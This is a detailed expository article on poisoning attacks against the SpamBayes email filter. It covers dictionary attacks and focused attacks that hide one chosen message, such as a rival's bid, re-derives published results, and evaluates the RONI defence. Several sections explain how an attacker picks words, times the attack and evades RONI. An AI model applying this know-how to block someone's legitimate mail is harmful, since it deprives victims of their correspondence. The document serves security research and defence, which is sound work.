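If adding a word to the attack message doesn't change the filter's score for any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score, then an extra word can only help the attacker or make no difference. The best attack message therefore contains every possible word. No one can send such a message, but an attacker who knows only the victim's language can come close by sending a dictionary of that language. An attacker who knows exactly which words the next message will contain can do equally well with those words alone.

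Most real attackers would have partial knowledge, such as the jargon of the victim's trade. Nelson and colleagues thought it should be possible to use such knowledge to derive the best attack message of limited length, but left this to future work. This problem is the more practical one because a real attacker has to choose which words to leave out.

The first property holds. Extra spam dilutes the scores of the words it omits, as in Graham-Cumming's test, regardless of which other words it contains. In the example, leaving out the common word lowers its raw score from 0.091 to 0.089, which gives the attacker one more reason to include it. The drop is very small compared with the gain from including the word, and a word that has occurred only in ham loses nothing, because its raw score is already 0.

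The second property doesn't quite hold. Nelson acknowledges that a message's score can fall when a token's score rises, because SpamBayes selects at most 150 tokens to score a message and excludes those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. He therefore describes the attack as optimal only for a simplified problem that leaves out this selection. Solving the original problem would generally require knowing future messages exactly, and even then it would be a hard combinatorial problem.

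To see how the exception arises, suppose a message has one selected token, which scores 0.99, so the message also scores 0.99. It contains another word that scores 0.59, which the filter ignores. If poisoning raises this word's score to 0.61, the filter begins to count it. The word is only weak evidence of spam and dilutes the strong evidence from the first token, so the message score falls to 0.94.

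The limit of 150 tokens does not cause this problem by itself. When a message has more than 150 usable tokens, a hammy word whose score rises may lose its place to another word. That word was no further from 0.5 than the hammy word originally was, so its score is at least as high as the hammy word's original score, and the swap can't lower the message score. In a long message the limit may even help the attacker. The poisoned rare word, at 0.95, is further from 0.5 than the common hammy word was even before the attack, so words like it can displace the remaining evidence for ham from the calculation.

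Including a word in the attack can also lower its token score, in what Nelson calls unusual circumstances. Under the formulas, this can happen when spam greatly outnumbers ham. For example, in a training set of 100 ham and 9,900 spam messages, a word that has occurred in one ham message and no spam has a token score of 0.16, mostly because of the default. One attack message containing the word makes its raw score 0.01 and increases the weight given to that raw score, so the token score drops to 0.10. With 101 attack messages, the token score rises to 0.50.

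These exceptions mean that the attack is not strictly optimal against the real filter. They help the defender little, since they involve small changes or very lopsided training sets. In the tests, the version with every token also does far more damage than either of the realistic word lists.

### Three word lists

Nelson and colleagues compared three versions of the attack. The first simulated the ideal attack message, which contains every possible token, including symbols and misspellings. The second used the 98,568-word dictionary of GNU Aspell, a free spelling checker. The third used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of English postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

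The two realistic lists, the Usenet list and the Aspell dictionary, share about 61,000 words. Some 29,000 others are only on the Usenet list, and 37,500 are only in the dictionary. The Usenet list has slang and common misspellings that people also use in their email, while the dictionary has correct words that hardly anyone writes. Some dictionary entries are also of little use against SpamBayes, because it gives words of more than twelve characters shared generic tokens instead of scoring them individually.

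For the main test, the researchers drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from the TREC corpus. Like Stern and colleagues, they used tenfold cross-validation, which rotates the training and test sets. They tested six attack fractions between 0.1 and 10 per cent and reported only the effect on ham, because the effect on spam was marginal.

At an attack fraction of 1 per cent, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of the ham. The Aspell version did significantly less damage, despite its longer list. The version with every token quickly made the filter mark all ham as spam. The researchers concluded that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter after any of the three attacks.

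They also tried inboxes of 2,000 messages and inboxes with more spam than ham. Barreno, whose thesis includes tests with up to 90 per cent spam, found that neither the size of the inbox nor its share of spam made much difference. Judging by the formulas, this is probably because words that are rare in ham still get high scores. If 9,000 of the 10,000 messages are spam, the 101 attack messages make up about 1.1 per cent of the spam instead of 2, but a word that occurs in one ham message in a thousand still gets a score of about 0.92.

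The published accounts disagree about the headers of the dictionary messages. According to the 2008 paper, they were empty. Barreno writes that each message carried the header of a real spam message, yet he reports the same 36 per cent. The choice should matter little for ham, because most tokens in spam headers are not the ones that make legitimate mail look legitimate.

The abstract of *Misleading Learners* gives the attacker's share as 1 per cent of the "spam training messages", whereas the 2008 paper refers to all training messages. In an inbox that is half spam, 1 per cent of the spam would be only about 50 messages. These would still raise the rare word's score in the example to about 0.90, but the common word's only to 0.17. The 36 per cent figure is for the larger attack, with 101 messages.

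### The same attacks on smaller inboxes

Barreno and colleagues published another set of results in 2010, for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again half spam. The attack fraction was 1 per cent, or about ten messages. The table gives their results for undefended filters. Some rows don't add up to 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Training data | Ham classified as ham | Ham classified as unsure | Ham classified as spam | Spam classified as spam |
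|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet attack used only ten messages, though each was enormous. For a user with 100 legitimate messages a day, it would send about 24 to the spam folder and mark another 29 as unsure. Without the attack, the filter would send almost none to spam and mark two or three as unsure.

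The large gap between the Usenet version and the version with every token shows how much of the evidence for ham lies outside any general word list, presumably in names, addresses, technical terms and header tokens. An attacker who knew more of these could improve on the result in the third row of the table and approach the one in the fourth. Even with every token poisoned, the filter accepted 4.6 per cent of the ham. Some messages evidently contain enough tokens that are common in ham and rare in spam, and about ten attack messages are too few to make those tokens count as evidence of spam.

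The Usenet attack pushed 53 per cent of ham out of the ham class in 2010, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 36 per cent reported in 2008, so the two don't show that small inboxes are more vulnerable. The 2008 figure is a single total for "misclassification", while the 2010 table separates spam from unsure. If the 36 per cent refers only to ham marked as spam, the matching figure for 2010 is 24 per cent, which is lower than the 2008 figure. The two studies also used different samples and divided them differently into training and test messages.

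The size of the training set might make a difference, since a filter trained on 500 ham messages has seen fewer of the words in legitimate mail than one trained on 5,000. The filter ignores unseen words until the attack, when ten attack messages are enough to give each of them a score of about 0.98. But Barreno found little difference between inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages. The results agree on the order of the three versions and on the main finding, that an attack fraction of 1 per cent does serious damage with either word list.

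The last column of the table shows that the poisoned filters caught 98 per cent or more of the spam, while the clean filter caught 80 per cent and marked most of the rest as unsure. This agrees with the proof by Stern and colleagues that adding common words to spam can only raise message scores. A user who leaves a poisoned filter running and never looks in the spam folder will therefore see less advertising. The attack helps the spammer only if the user notices the lost mail and responds by turning off the filter or searching its folders.

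A user might also correct the filter, but the formulas suggest that this would work slowly. Marking lost messages as ham adds them to the ham class, but a word that occurs in one legitimate message in a thousand will still occur at about that rate however many the user adds, so its g(w) stays at about 0.001. To bring the word's raw score back below 0.5, the filter would need about 100,000 spam messages without the word, besides the 101 that contain it. Corrections should work faster in a filter that trains only on mistakes, because the lost messages contain more of the poisoned words than other mail does. Deleting the training data and starting again would be quicker still, though the attacker could then send another batch. The Berkeley experiments tested the filter straight after training and did not track its recovery.

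### One per cent of the messages, most of the text

The attack fraction is measured in messages, and attack messages are far longer than ordinary ones, as Nelson and colleagues themselves pointed out. In their main test, 204 attack messages made up 2 per cent of the training set. With the Usenet list, these messages contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the 10,000 original messages combined, and with the Aspell dictionary, about 7 times as many.

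By these figures, an original message averaged about 290 tokens, so a single Usenet attack message was as long as about 310 original messages. At an attack fraction of 2 per cent, the attacker had written about 86 per cent of all the tokens in the training data. At 1 per cent, the fraction used in the headline result, the attacker had still written about three quarters of them.

The researchers replied that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens, though they granted that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect. Their reply is fair for a person looking down a list of messages, who would hardly notice 101 pieces of spam among 5,000. It is weaker for a program, since a message's length is one of the easiest things to check automatically. If a word and the space after it take up eight characters on average, a Usenet attack message is about 720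 kilobytes of plain text, and very few people send emails that long.

SpamBayes gives every training message the same weight, whatever its length, so the percentage of training messages that come from the attacker correctly describes the attacker's influence on the filter. But it greatly understates how much text the attacker has to send and how conspicuous the attack is.

A shorter word list would reduce the problem. Huang and colleagues include a version with only the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words. This would cut each message to about 200 kilobytes, but the message would still have nearly 90 times as many tokens as the average one in the corpus. They also state that an attacker who knows more about the words used in email can select a smaller dictionary that is at least as effective. Other researchers later tried attack messages of ordinary length.

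### Limiting the tokens per message

When Mason told the SpamBayes mailing list about the Berkeley paper, he wondered how big the attack messages would have to be for a few of them to affect training. He suggested that limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message might help. He reported no test of this, but the filter's formulas show roughly what it would do.

Suppose the filter learns at most 300 tokens from any message, about the average length in the corpus. An attacker with 90,000 words then needs 300 messages to get each word into the training data once. With only 101 messages, about two thirds of the words or more won't appear, and most of the others will appear once. A single appearance in spam raises the score of the rare word in the example from 0.04 to about 0.19, which still counts as evidence for ham.

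The attacker could send more messages, but most of them wouldn't contain any given word, which would limit how far its score could rise. Putting each of the 90,000 words into 101 messages would take 30,300 messages, about three times as many as in the original inbox. Each word would then occur in less than 0.3 per cent of the spam, and the rare word would score about 0.74, compared with 0.95 in the unrestricted attack. Even an unlimited number of messages could not raise that score above about 0.77, because an attacker who treats all the words equally can put each one in at most one in 300 attack messages.

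A smarter attacker would shorten the list. With 5,000 words and 1,000 messages of 300 words each, every word appears in 60 messages and the rare word scores about 0.91. This would work against those 5,000 words, but the attack messages would make up about 9 per cent of the training set instead of 1 per cent, and the attack would miss the many rarer words that made the original so effective. The attacker would also gain less from the remaining words, because they are more frequent and their scores are harder to shift.

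With this limit, the filter would learn from only part of the vocabulary in a long legitimate message, such as a newsletter or a report. The filter would also need a rule for choosing which tokens to keep, and an attacker who knew the rule could write messages to exploit it. For instance, if the filter kept the first 300 tokens, the attacker would put the most useful words at the top.

A limit of this size would therefore weaken an attack on legitimate mail in general, because that attack needs a huge vocabulary. It would hardly hinder an attacker who wants to block one particular message, because the words of a typical message would fit within the limit.

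## How does a focused attack block one chosen message?

Nelson and colleagues illustrate a focused attack with a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably contain, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it classifies the rival's bid as spam or unsure, and the customer may award the contract without reading it.

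Barreno and colleagues give another example, in which a business owner stops a competitor from receiving email orders. This attack targets a type of message rather than a single one. Orders for the same products share many words, so one batch of attack mail might block a whole series of them. The security company Kaspersky later tried this broader kind of attack on mail from one company.

### What the contractor has to know and send

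The contractor doesn't need access to the customer's mail or to the filter. The rival's website will probably name its products and some of its staff. If bids follow a common template, as Nelson and colleagues suggest they may, the contractor already knows much of the remaining wording. The contractor also needs to know roughly when the bid will arrive, because the filter must retrain on the attack mail before then. If the filter retrains weekly, spam sent the day before the deadline will probably be too late.

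Using the template could also block the contractor's own bid, a drawback the Berkeley papers don't discuss. Both bids will contain the template's wording and the project's name, so if the attack poisons these words, the filter may block both. The contractor can reduce this risk by choosing mostly words that only the rival will use, but that leaves fewer words to poison.

An established rival takes more attack messages to block than a new one because its name already appears in the customer's legitimate mail. If the customer has never received mail mentioning the rival, the rival's name has the default score of 0.5, which the filter ignores. Five attack messages raise that score to 0.96. But if the name already occurs in 50 of 5,000 ham messages and none of 5,000 spam messages, the contractor needs about 50 attack messages just to raise its score to 0.5.

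Each attack message contains the guessed words and may contain other text, such as an advertisement that makes it look like ordinary spam. The extra words don't weaken the attack, because the filter scores each word separately. A message with the vocabulary of a single bid can be as short as the bid.

A hundred spam messages naming the same company might still look odd to the person who reads the bids. If the whole organisation shares one filter, the contractor can send them all to other employees instead.

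### Why the customer may notice nothing

A focused attack works best if the victim notices nothing and keeps using the filter, whereas a dictionary attack works only if the victim notices missing mail. The focused attack affects little other mail because a legitimate message must contain many of the poisoned words before the filter classifies it differently.

Suppose a legitimate message has twenty selected tokens. Each token's score rises from 0.04 to 0.95 if 101 attack messages contain it, as with the rare word in the earlier example. The table gives the message score for different numbers of poisoned tokens.

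| Poisoned tokens, of 20 | Message score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | Ham |
| 5 | 0.08 | Ham |
| 6 | 0.20 | Unsure |
| 10 | 0.49 | Unsure |
| 16 | 0.97 | Spam |
| 18 | 1.00 | Spam |

A message from another supplier might contain two of the poisoned words, but the filter would still accept it easily. The targeted bid contains many more of them. Very common words, such as "price" or "please", will occur in both messages, but they are hard to poison.

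The attack also slightly lowers the scores of words it leaves out, through the dilution described earlier, but this will hardly ever change a verdict.

Besides the bid, the attack is most likely to block messages that resemble it, such as later letters from the rival, bids from similar firms, and replies in which colleagues quote the bid. If the customer regularly corresponds with the rival, the sudden lack of messages might reveal the attack. The Berkeley group published results only for the target messages, so it is not known how often a focused attack blocks other mail. But the group found that its RONI defence, which tests each training message's effect on a sample of mail, misses most focused attack messages. This suggests that the attack usually has little effect on other mail.

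### One problem with different knowledge

Nelson and colleagues treat the focused and dictionary attacks as two solutions to the problem of raising the expected score of the victim's next legitimate message. The attacks differ in p, the list of probabilities that each word will appear in that message.

An attacker who knows nothing about the target message treats all possible messages as equally likely and has to use a dictionary. If the attacker knows the exact text, the probability of appearing in the message is 1 for every word in it and 0 for every other word. Leaving out the words with probability 0 makes the attack messages shorter and does less harm to other mail.

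If this reasoning is right, a focused attack with perfect knowledge should affect its target about as much as a dictionary attack with every token affects legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 results fit this prediction. The filter classified 86 per cent of the targets of focused attacks with perfect knowledge as spam and 14 per cent as unsure. Under the dictionary attack with every token, it classified 83 per cent of legitimate mail as spam and 12 per cent as unsure.

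The contractor can predict some of the words in the rival's bid, but not all of them. The rival's name will almost certainly appear, the name of a particular product probably will, and the name of a particular engineer might. The contractor could start with the most likely words and keep adding less likely ones. A longer list will contain more of the words in the bid, but also more of the words in everyone else's mail. As the list grows, the focused attack turns into a dictionary attack, and the customer becomes more likely to notice.

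### Guessing part of the message

Nelson and colleagues simulated attackers with partial knowledge by having them guess the tokens in the target message. The attacker guesses each token correctly with probability p, which is now the same for every token. If the target has 200 tokens and p is 0.3, the attacker guesses about 60 of them correctly.

The attacker apparently guesses once per target and uses the same tokens in every attack message, since the published plots divide each target's tokens into those in the attack and those not in it. If the attacker guessed again for each message, then with 100 attack messages and a p of 0.3, each token would appear in about 30 messages, and almost none would be left out of the attack.

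This model can be used to measure how the attack improves as the attacker knows more, but it treats all tokens as equally easy to guess. In reality, an outsider can easily guess common words and the wording of a template, though these also tend to be harder to poison. Prices, reference numbers and the names of junior staff are much harder to guess.

When an attacker guesses half of the target's selected tokens, the verdict can depend on which half. Suppose that ten of the target's twenty selected tokens are like the common word in the earlier example, and the other ten are rare words like those in the table. The attacker guesses ten of the twenty and sends 101 attack messages. If the guessed tokens are the common ones, their scores rise only from 0.09 to 0.23 and the message still scores 0.00. If they are the rare ones, the message scores 0.57 and the filter marks it as unsure.

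The model therefore overestimates an attacker who knows only everyday business English, but it may underestimate the contractor, who knows the rival's product names. Those names are probably rare in the customer's mail and are among the best words to poison.

An attacker's real knowledge of a message also comes in blocks. A contractor with a copy of a rival's last bid will know most of the wording of the next one, but with the wrong template may know very little of it. The share of tokens guessed correctly varies much less when each guess is independent. For a target with 300 tokens and a p of 0.3, that share will nearly always fall between 25 and 35 per cent.

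Finally, the model counts only correct guesses. The simulated attacker receives tokens from the target itself, whereas a real attacker would have to list likely tokens and hope that enough of them appear in the bid. Guessing 60 tokens correctly might take a list of several hundred. Wrong guesses don't make the target less likely to be blocked, but they may cause the filter to block other mail. The Berkeley experiments measure what happens when an attacker knows 30 per cent of a message, but they don't test whether an outsider could know that much.

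### The 2008 experiment

Nelson and colleagues began with a clean inbox of 5,000 messages from the TREC corpus, half of them spam. They picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and attacked each one separately. Each attack message had the complete header of a randomly chosen spam message. They repeated the experiment five times with new random samples.

In one test, the researchers sent 300 attack messages and varied p between 0.1 and 0.9. The attack became more effective as p rose. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the tokens, the filter no longer accepted 60 per cent of the targets as ham. In their introduction, the researchers put the success rate of a well-informed attacker at 90 per cent.

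Another test held p at 0.5 and varied the number of attack messages. With 100 messages, the filter misclassified 32 per cent of the targets. Since 32 per cent of 20 targets is not a whole number, the figure is probably an average over the five repetitions, or 32 out of 100 attacks.

The two results are consistent, even though the second attacker knew more and achieved less. That attacker sent only a third as many messages, and it takes many attack messages to shift the scores of tokens that are fairly common in ham. Still, a 32 per cent success rate is modest for someone who knows half the words of a message before it is sent.

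### Token scores before and after

The researchers also plotted how the attack changed the token scores of three target messages. After the attack, the filter classified one as spam, marked one as unsure and still accepted one as ham. Each point represents a token, with its score before the attack on the horizontal axis and its score afterwards on the vertical axis. Tokens whose scores didn't change lie on the diagonal.

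The tokens that the attacker guessed typically lie well above the diagonal because their scores rose a great deal. The other tokens lie slightly below it because of the dilution described above, which is much too weak to cancel the rise in the guessed tokens' scores. Nelson and colleagues conclude that an attacker can do substantial damage while guessing only a small share of the tokens. Histograms along the edges of each plot show the overall distribution of scores before and after the attack.

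According to Barreno, whose thesis contains similar plots, the attacker knew only 10 per cent of the tokens in these examples. Poisoning 10 per cent of the twenty rare tokens in the table did not change the verdict. But the table includes only tokens that already counted towards the message score. Real messages also contain many tokens that the filter ignores, and poisoning one makes the filter count it as evidence of spam.

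As an extreme example, suppose a message has 100 tokens, of which ten score 0.04 and the other 90 have never occurred in training. The filter accepts the message because of those ten. An attacker who guesses ten of the message's tokens at random will typically get one of the low-scoring tokens and nine unseen ones. After 101 attack messages, nine tokens strongly indicate ham and ten strongly indicate spam. The message then scores about 0.5, which makes the filter unsure, although the attacker guessed only a tenth of the tokens.

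It is harder to explain why the filter classified one of the plotted targets as spam, because in the 2010 results it classified no target as spam when the attacker guessed only 10 per cent of the target's tokens. The plotted attack may have used more messages, or the target may have contained unusually little evidence that it was legitimate. Either way, the plotted result is probably not typical of an attacker who knows so little.

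### The 2010 results

Barreno and colleagues tested 35 focused attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Each attack consisted of about ten messages, an attack fraction of 1 per cent. The table shows how the filter classified the targets when it had no defence.

| Tokens guessed | Target classified as ham | Target classified as unsure | Target classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
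| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

With 30 per cent of the tokens guessed, the focused attack already did more damage to its targets than the Usenet dictionary attack did to ham in general. The filter accepted 30 per cent of the targets, compared with 47 per cent of ham after the Usenet attack. The focused attacker also sent far less text. Ten messages of average length contain about 2,900 tokens, compared with 900,000 in ten copies of the Usenet list.

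The table also shows that many of the successful attacks only made the filter unsure. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the tokens, the filter marked 65 per cent of the targets as unsure and classified only 5.2 per cent as spam. Similarly, in the example with twenty tokens, six poisoned tokens are enough to make the message unsure, but it takes sixteen to make it spam.

Nelson and colleagues count an unsure verdict as nearly as bad for the user as a false positive. This makes sense for a dictionary attack, which makes the filter mark so many messages as unsure that checking them is no longer worthwhile, but it makes less sense for a focused attack, which adds perhaps one message to the few that the user checks anyway. If the mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the customer will see the bid there. If it moves them to a separate folder, the customer will find the bid when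 they next check that folder, possibly after the deadline.

The contractor can count on hiding the bid only if the filter classifies it as spam. This happens 23 per cent of the time when the attacker guesses half of the bid's tokens, and 79 per cent of the time when the attacker guesses 90 per cent of them. Someone who knows 90 per cent of a rival's bid in advance probably has a copy of the template or a draft. The contractor also gets no confirmation that the attack has worked, because the filter doesn't report its classifications to senders.

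Even when the attacker guessed every token, the filter marked 14 per cent of the targets as unsure rather than spam, probably because ten attack messages were too few to change the scores of tokens that are common in ham.

### Two discrepancies in the published figures

Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 attack messages in their first test as 16 per cent of the original number of training messages, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000. The simplest explanation is that "16" is a misprint for "6", but the error could be in the 300 instead, because the attack fractions they list for the experiment run from 2 to 50 per cent in steps of 2 and so include both figures. Sixteen per cent would be 800 messages, and if they sent that many, the 60 per cent success rate took far more attack mail than they reported.

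Barreno's thesis doesn't resolve this. He repeated the experiment with an inbox of 10,000 messages and again described 300 attack messages as 16 per cent, although they would now be 3 per cent. He doesn't explain the figure and may have copied it from the earlier paper.

The other discrepancy, in the attack's success rate, matters more. In the 2008 results, an attacker who guessed half the tokens and sent 100 messages to an inbox of 5,000 changed the filter's classification of 32 per cent of the target messages. In the 2010 results, with the same share of tokens guessed and an attack fraction half as large, the figure was 94 per cent.

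The formulas predict the opposite. If a word occurs in 1 per cent of ham and in no spam, 100 attack messages would raise its score to 0.79 in the 2008 experiment. In the 2010 experiment, with about 500 ham and 500 spam messages, ten attack messages would raise it to only 0.66. A smaller inbox helps the attacker by leaving more of the target's words unseen, as the example with 100 tokens showed. But this can't be the main reason, because Barreno also found very strong effects in his inbox of 10,000.

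Barreno ran each of 20 attacks ten times, on different parts of the data. When the attacker knew half the tokens, all the targets changed class, and the filter classified 75 per cent of them as spam. With 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified nearly all the targets. Barreno gives the inbox size for this last result as 5,000 in the text but 10,000 in the graph's caption. His summary nevertheless repeats the weaker figure from 2008, a 60 per cent success rate when the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each token.

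The 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues includes a graph for an inbox of 5,000 messages and 200 random targets, in which the attacker guesses each token with a probability of 50 per cent. They describe the effect as comparable to that of the Usenet dictionary attack. But in their table, the focused attack with half the tokens guessed is much stronger, pushing 94 per cent of its targets out of the ham class, while the Usenet attack pushes out 53 per cent of ham. They do not comment on the difference. The abstract of *Misleading Learners* claims success for the focused attack but gives no rate.

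The Berkeley group later reported two changes it made when rerunning the 2008 experiment on 10,000 messages. The attacker now knew a fixed share of each target's tokens, instead of guessing each token with a fixed probability. The researchers also chose only targets with more than 100 tokens. They considered the new results more accurate. The same changes probably apply to the 2010 table, which also gives the percentage of tokens guessed.

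The first change should make little difference to a long message. With 300 tokens and a p of 0.5, the share guessed will usually be within three percentage points of 50 per cent anyway. The share varies more in a short message, but it will be above 50 per cent about as often as below it.

The exclusion of short messages could matter more. A short message has few words in its body, so more of the evidence about it comes from the header, which the attacker can't imitate. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the attack works on nearly every long message, a success rate of 32 per cent means that at most about a third of the 2008 targets had more than 100 tokens. That seems low, because the average message in the corpus had about 290, although a few very long messages could have raised that average.

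A third change may also have contributed, though the researchers do not offer it as an explanation. Part of an email's header describes the format of the body, such as plain text or an encoded form. When Barreno combined real spam headers with his own attack text, he made sure this description matched the new body. The 2008 paper mentions no such step. If some of the 2008 attack messages had mismatched headers, SpamBayes may have misread their bodies and failed to learn the poisoned words, which would have made the attack look weaker than it was.

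## Can a filter reject training mail that would harm it?

Poisoned mail does no damage until the filter trains on it, so a defender can test each message first. One test is to train a trial copy of the filter on the message and count how many verdicts get worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed this test in 2008, in the same paper as the attacks, and called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures the harm directly, so it doesn't depend on spotting long word lists or odd headers, which an attacker could disguise.

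Huang and colleagues count RONI as data sanitization, the removal of suspect examples before training. They think sanitization may often be the only realistic way to get acceptable results from a learner under this kind of attack.

### How RONI tests a message

Barreno and colleagues described the full procedure in 2010. It starts with labelled messages that the defender trusts and a batch of new messages, called candidates.

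1. Set aside some of the trusted messages at random as a calibration set.
2. From the rest, draw several pairs of sets at random. Each pair consists of a training set and a quiz set with no message in common, though different pairs may overlap.
3. For each pair, train a classifier on the training set and count its correct verdicts on the quiz set, separately for ham and spam.
4. Add the candidate, with its label, to the training set, train again and repeat the count.
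5. Average the change in each count over all the pairs.
6. Test every calibration message in the same way, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the counts.
7. Reject the candidate if its average change, for either ham or spam, is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

In symbols, let h(i) be the number of correct ham verdicts for pair i without the candidate m, h′(i) the number with it, and k the number of pairs. The average change for ham is

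Δ(m) = (1 ÷ k) · Σ (h′(i) − h(i))

and RONI rejects m if

Δ(m) < median − 3 · SD

where the median and the standard deviation (SD) are those of Δ for the calibration messages. The calculation for spam is the same.

Suppose each quiz set has 50 ham and 50 spam messages, and the candidate is a dictionary message labelled as spam. The table shows possible results for three pairs.

| Correct verdicts | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average change |
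|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham, without the candidate | 45 | 43 | 47 | |
| Ham, with the candidate | 38 | 35 | 41 | −7 |
| Spam, without the candidate | 38 | 40 | 36 | |
| Spam, with the candidate | 41 | 42 | 40 | +3 |

If the calibration messages have a median change of 0 for ham and a standard deviation of 1.2, the threshold is −3.6. The candidate's average change of −7 is below that, so RONI rejects the candidate. An ordinary advertisement that changed the three ham counts by −1, 0 and −2 would have an average change of −1, so RONI would accept it.

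The separate counts matter because a dictionary attack makes the filter catch more spam. In the example, a single count of all correct verdicts would fall by only 4, because the additional spam caught would offset part of the drop in correctly classified ham.

### Why one message can do visible harm

A single dictionary message has little effect in a full inbox, but RONI makes the effect visible by using small training sets. In the 2010 trial, each training set had 100 messages, so adding one candidate was like an attack with an attack fraction of 1 per cent.

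With a training set of 50 ham and 50 spam messages, a word that occurs in one ham message and no spam has a token score of 0.16, and an unseen word has 0.5. If the filter then trains on one dictionary message that contains both words and is labeled spam, their scores rise to 0.50 and 0.84.

Suppose a legitimate quiz message contains ten words of each kind. Before the change, the filter uses only the ten words that indicate ham, and the message scores 0.01. Afterwards, it ignores those ten because their scores are too close to 0.5, and uses the other ten. The message now scores 0.99, so one dictionary message has moved it from clear ham to clear spam. Most real messages would change less because they also contain header tokens and common words.

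Smaller training sets would magnify the effect further, but they would also make the trial classifiers less reliable. An ordinary message could then change many classifications too, making it harder to distinguish from an attack.

### The 2008 trial

Nelson and colleagues first tried RONI with very small sets. They drew 20 training messages and 50 quiz messages from the filter's training mail, half of them spam, and repeated the draw five times. The candidates were 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, each tested 15 times.

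Every dictionary message reduced the number of correct ham verdicts by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these two figures would have rejected all the dictionary messages and accepted all the ordinary spam for training.

Half of the 50 quiz messages are ham, so a loss of 6.8 verdicts is about 27 per cent of the ham and a loss of 4.4 is about 18 per cent. One ordinary spam message could do this much harm because a filter with only 20 training messages has data on very few words, so each new message has a large effect.

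Nelson and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary. They tested no ordinary ham as candidates, so they could not measure how much legitimate mail RONI would reject. They also had no rule for setting the threshold in advance. A defender who doesn't know which messages are attacks can't set it by looking for the gap between the two groups, so the 2010 version sets it using calibration messages.

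On the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Amedee Van Gasse replied that he already did something similar by intuition, on the few occasions when he trained a filter by hand. A person would probably notice a message containing a whole dictionary. But intuition is a poor substitute for RONI when an attack message looks like ordinary spam, because the harm shows up only in how the filter classifies other mail.

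### The 2010 trial without an attack

Barreno and colleagues used trusted sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. In each run, they set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages for calibration. They then drew three pairs of training and quiz sets from the other 950, with 100 messages in each set. They repeated the test five times for each of 20 training-test splits of the data.

In a first test on 1,000 ordinary candidate messages, RONI rejected 2.8 per cent of the ham and 3.1 per cent of the spam. At those rates, an organisation that trained on 5,000 messages of each kind would lose about 140 ham and 155 spam messages from its training data.

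This is about ten times as many as the three-deviation rule would reject if the changes followed a bell curve. The tests for ham and spam would then together reject only about 0.3 per cent of ordinary candidates. Ordinary mail probably produces extreme changes more often than a bell curve would, and 50 calibration messages give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the 2008 trial, in which RONI accepted all 120 ordinary spam messages. If it had wrongly rejected spam at a rate of 3.1 per cent there too, the chance of that result would have been only about 2 per cent. The threshold may explain the difference, because in 2008 the researchers could choose one that fitted the results.

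The researchers then trained one filter on all 1,000 candidates and another on those that RONI had accepted. The table shows how the two filters classified test mail.

| Test mail | Training data | Classified as ham | Classified as unsure | Classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | All candidates | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Ham | After RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Spam | All candidates | 2.6% | 18% | 80% |
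| Spam | After RONI | 2.0% | 11% | 87% |

(In the text of their article, the researchers put the first figure at 98 per cent instead of 97.)

Removing a random 3 per cent of the training data would hardly affect a filter. But RONI removes unusual messages, and these may be the filter's only examples of certain kinds of legitimate mail. That could explain why the share of ham marked as unsure nearly doubled.

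Barreno and colleagues expected RONI to reduce accuracy, but they found that the filter caught more spam. They suggest that some innocent messages confuse the filter more than they help it, perhaps because they resemble attack messages. This may be right, but ham also moved towards unsure while unsure spam moved towards spam, as would happen if message scores had risen in general. RONI seems to have made the filter somewhat stricter rather than simply more accurate.

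Whether that is a good trade depends on the user. Out of 100 legitimate and 100 spam messages, the filter classifies about two fewer legitimate messages correctly and seven more spam messages correctly. Losing a legitimate message is much worse for the user than seeing a spam message, so many users would rather do without the change. But the loss is uncertain, because the 20 test sets contained only about 500 legitimate messages in total, and two percentage points of that is about ten messages.

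### RONI against dictionary attacks

RONI rejected every dictionary message, whether it contained the Aspell dictionary, the Usenet list or every possible token. Each message's effect on the verdicts was more than five standard deviations from the median, and the threshold for rejection was three.

Once RONI had removed all the attack messages, the filter performed exactly as it did after RONI without an attack, accepting 95 per cent of ham and catching 87 per cent of spam. Without RONI, the Usenet attack had cut the share of ham accepted to 47 per cent. A user facing that attack would accept the small loss in performance that RONI causes, but a user who is not attacked has the same loss with no benefit.

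The result applies to attackers who put their whole word list in each message and ignore the defence. Each message's large vocabulary makes it powerful but also easy for RONI to detect, because almost every legitimate message in the quiz sets contains some of the words.

### Why focused attacks pass

A focused attack message harms the filter's classification of one future message. RONI can measure harm only on the messages in its quiz sets, which may have little in common with the target message.

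In the rival's bid example, if no quiz message contains the poisoned names, those names' scores can rise to any level without changing any verdict. The bid's more common words occur in other mail, but they are hard to poison. RONI therefore measures little or no harm and accepts the attack messages.

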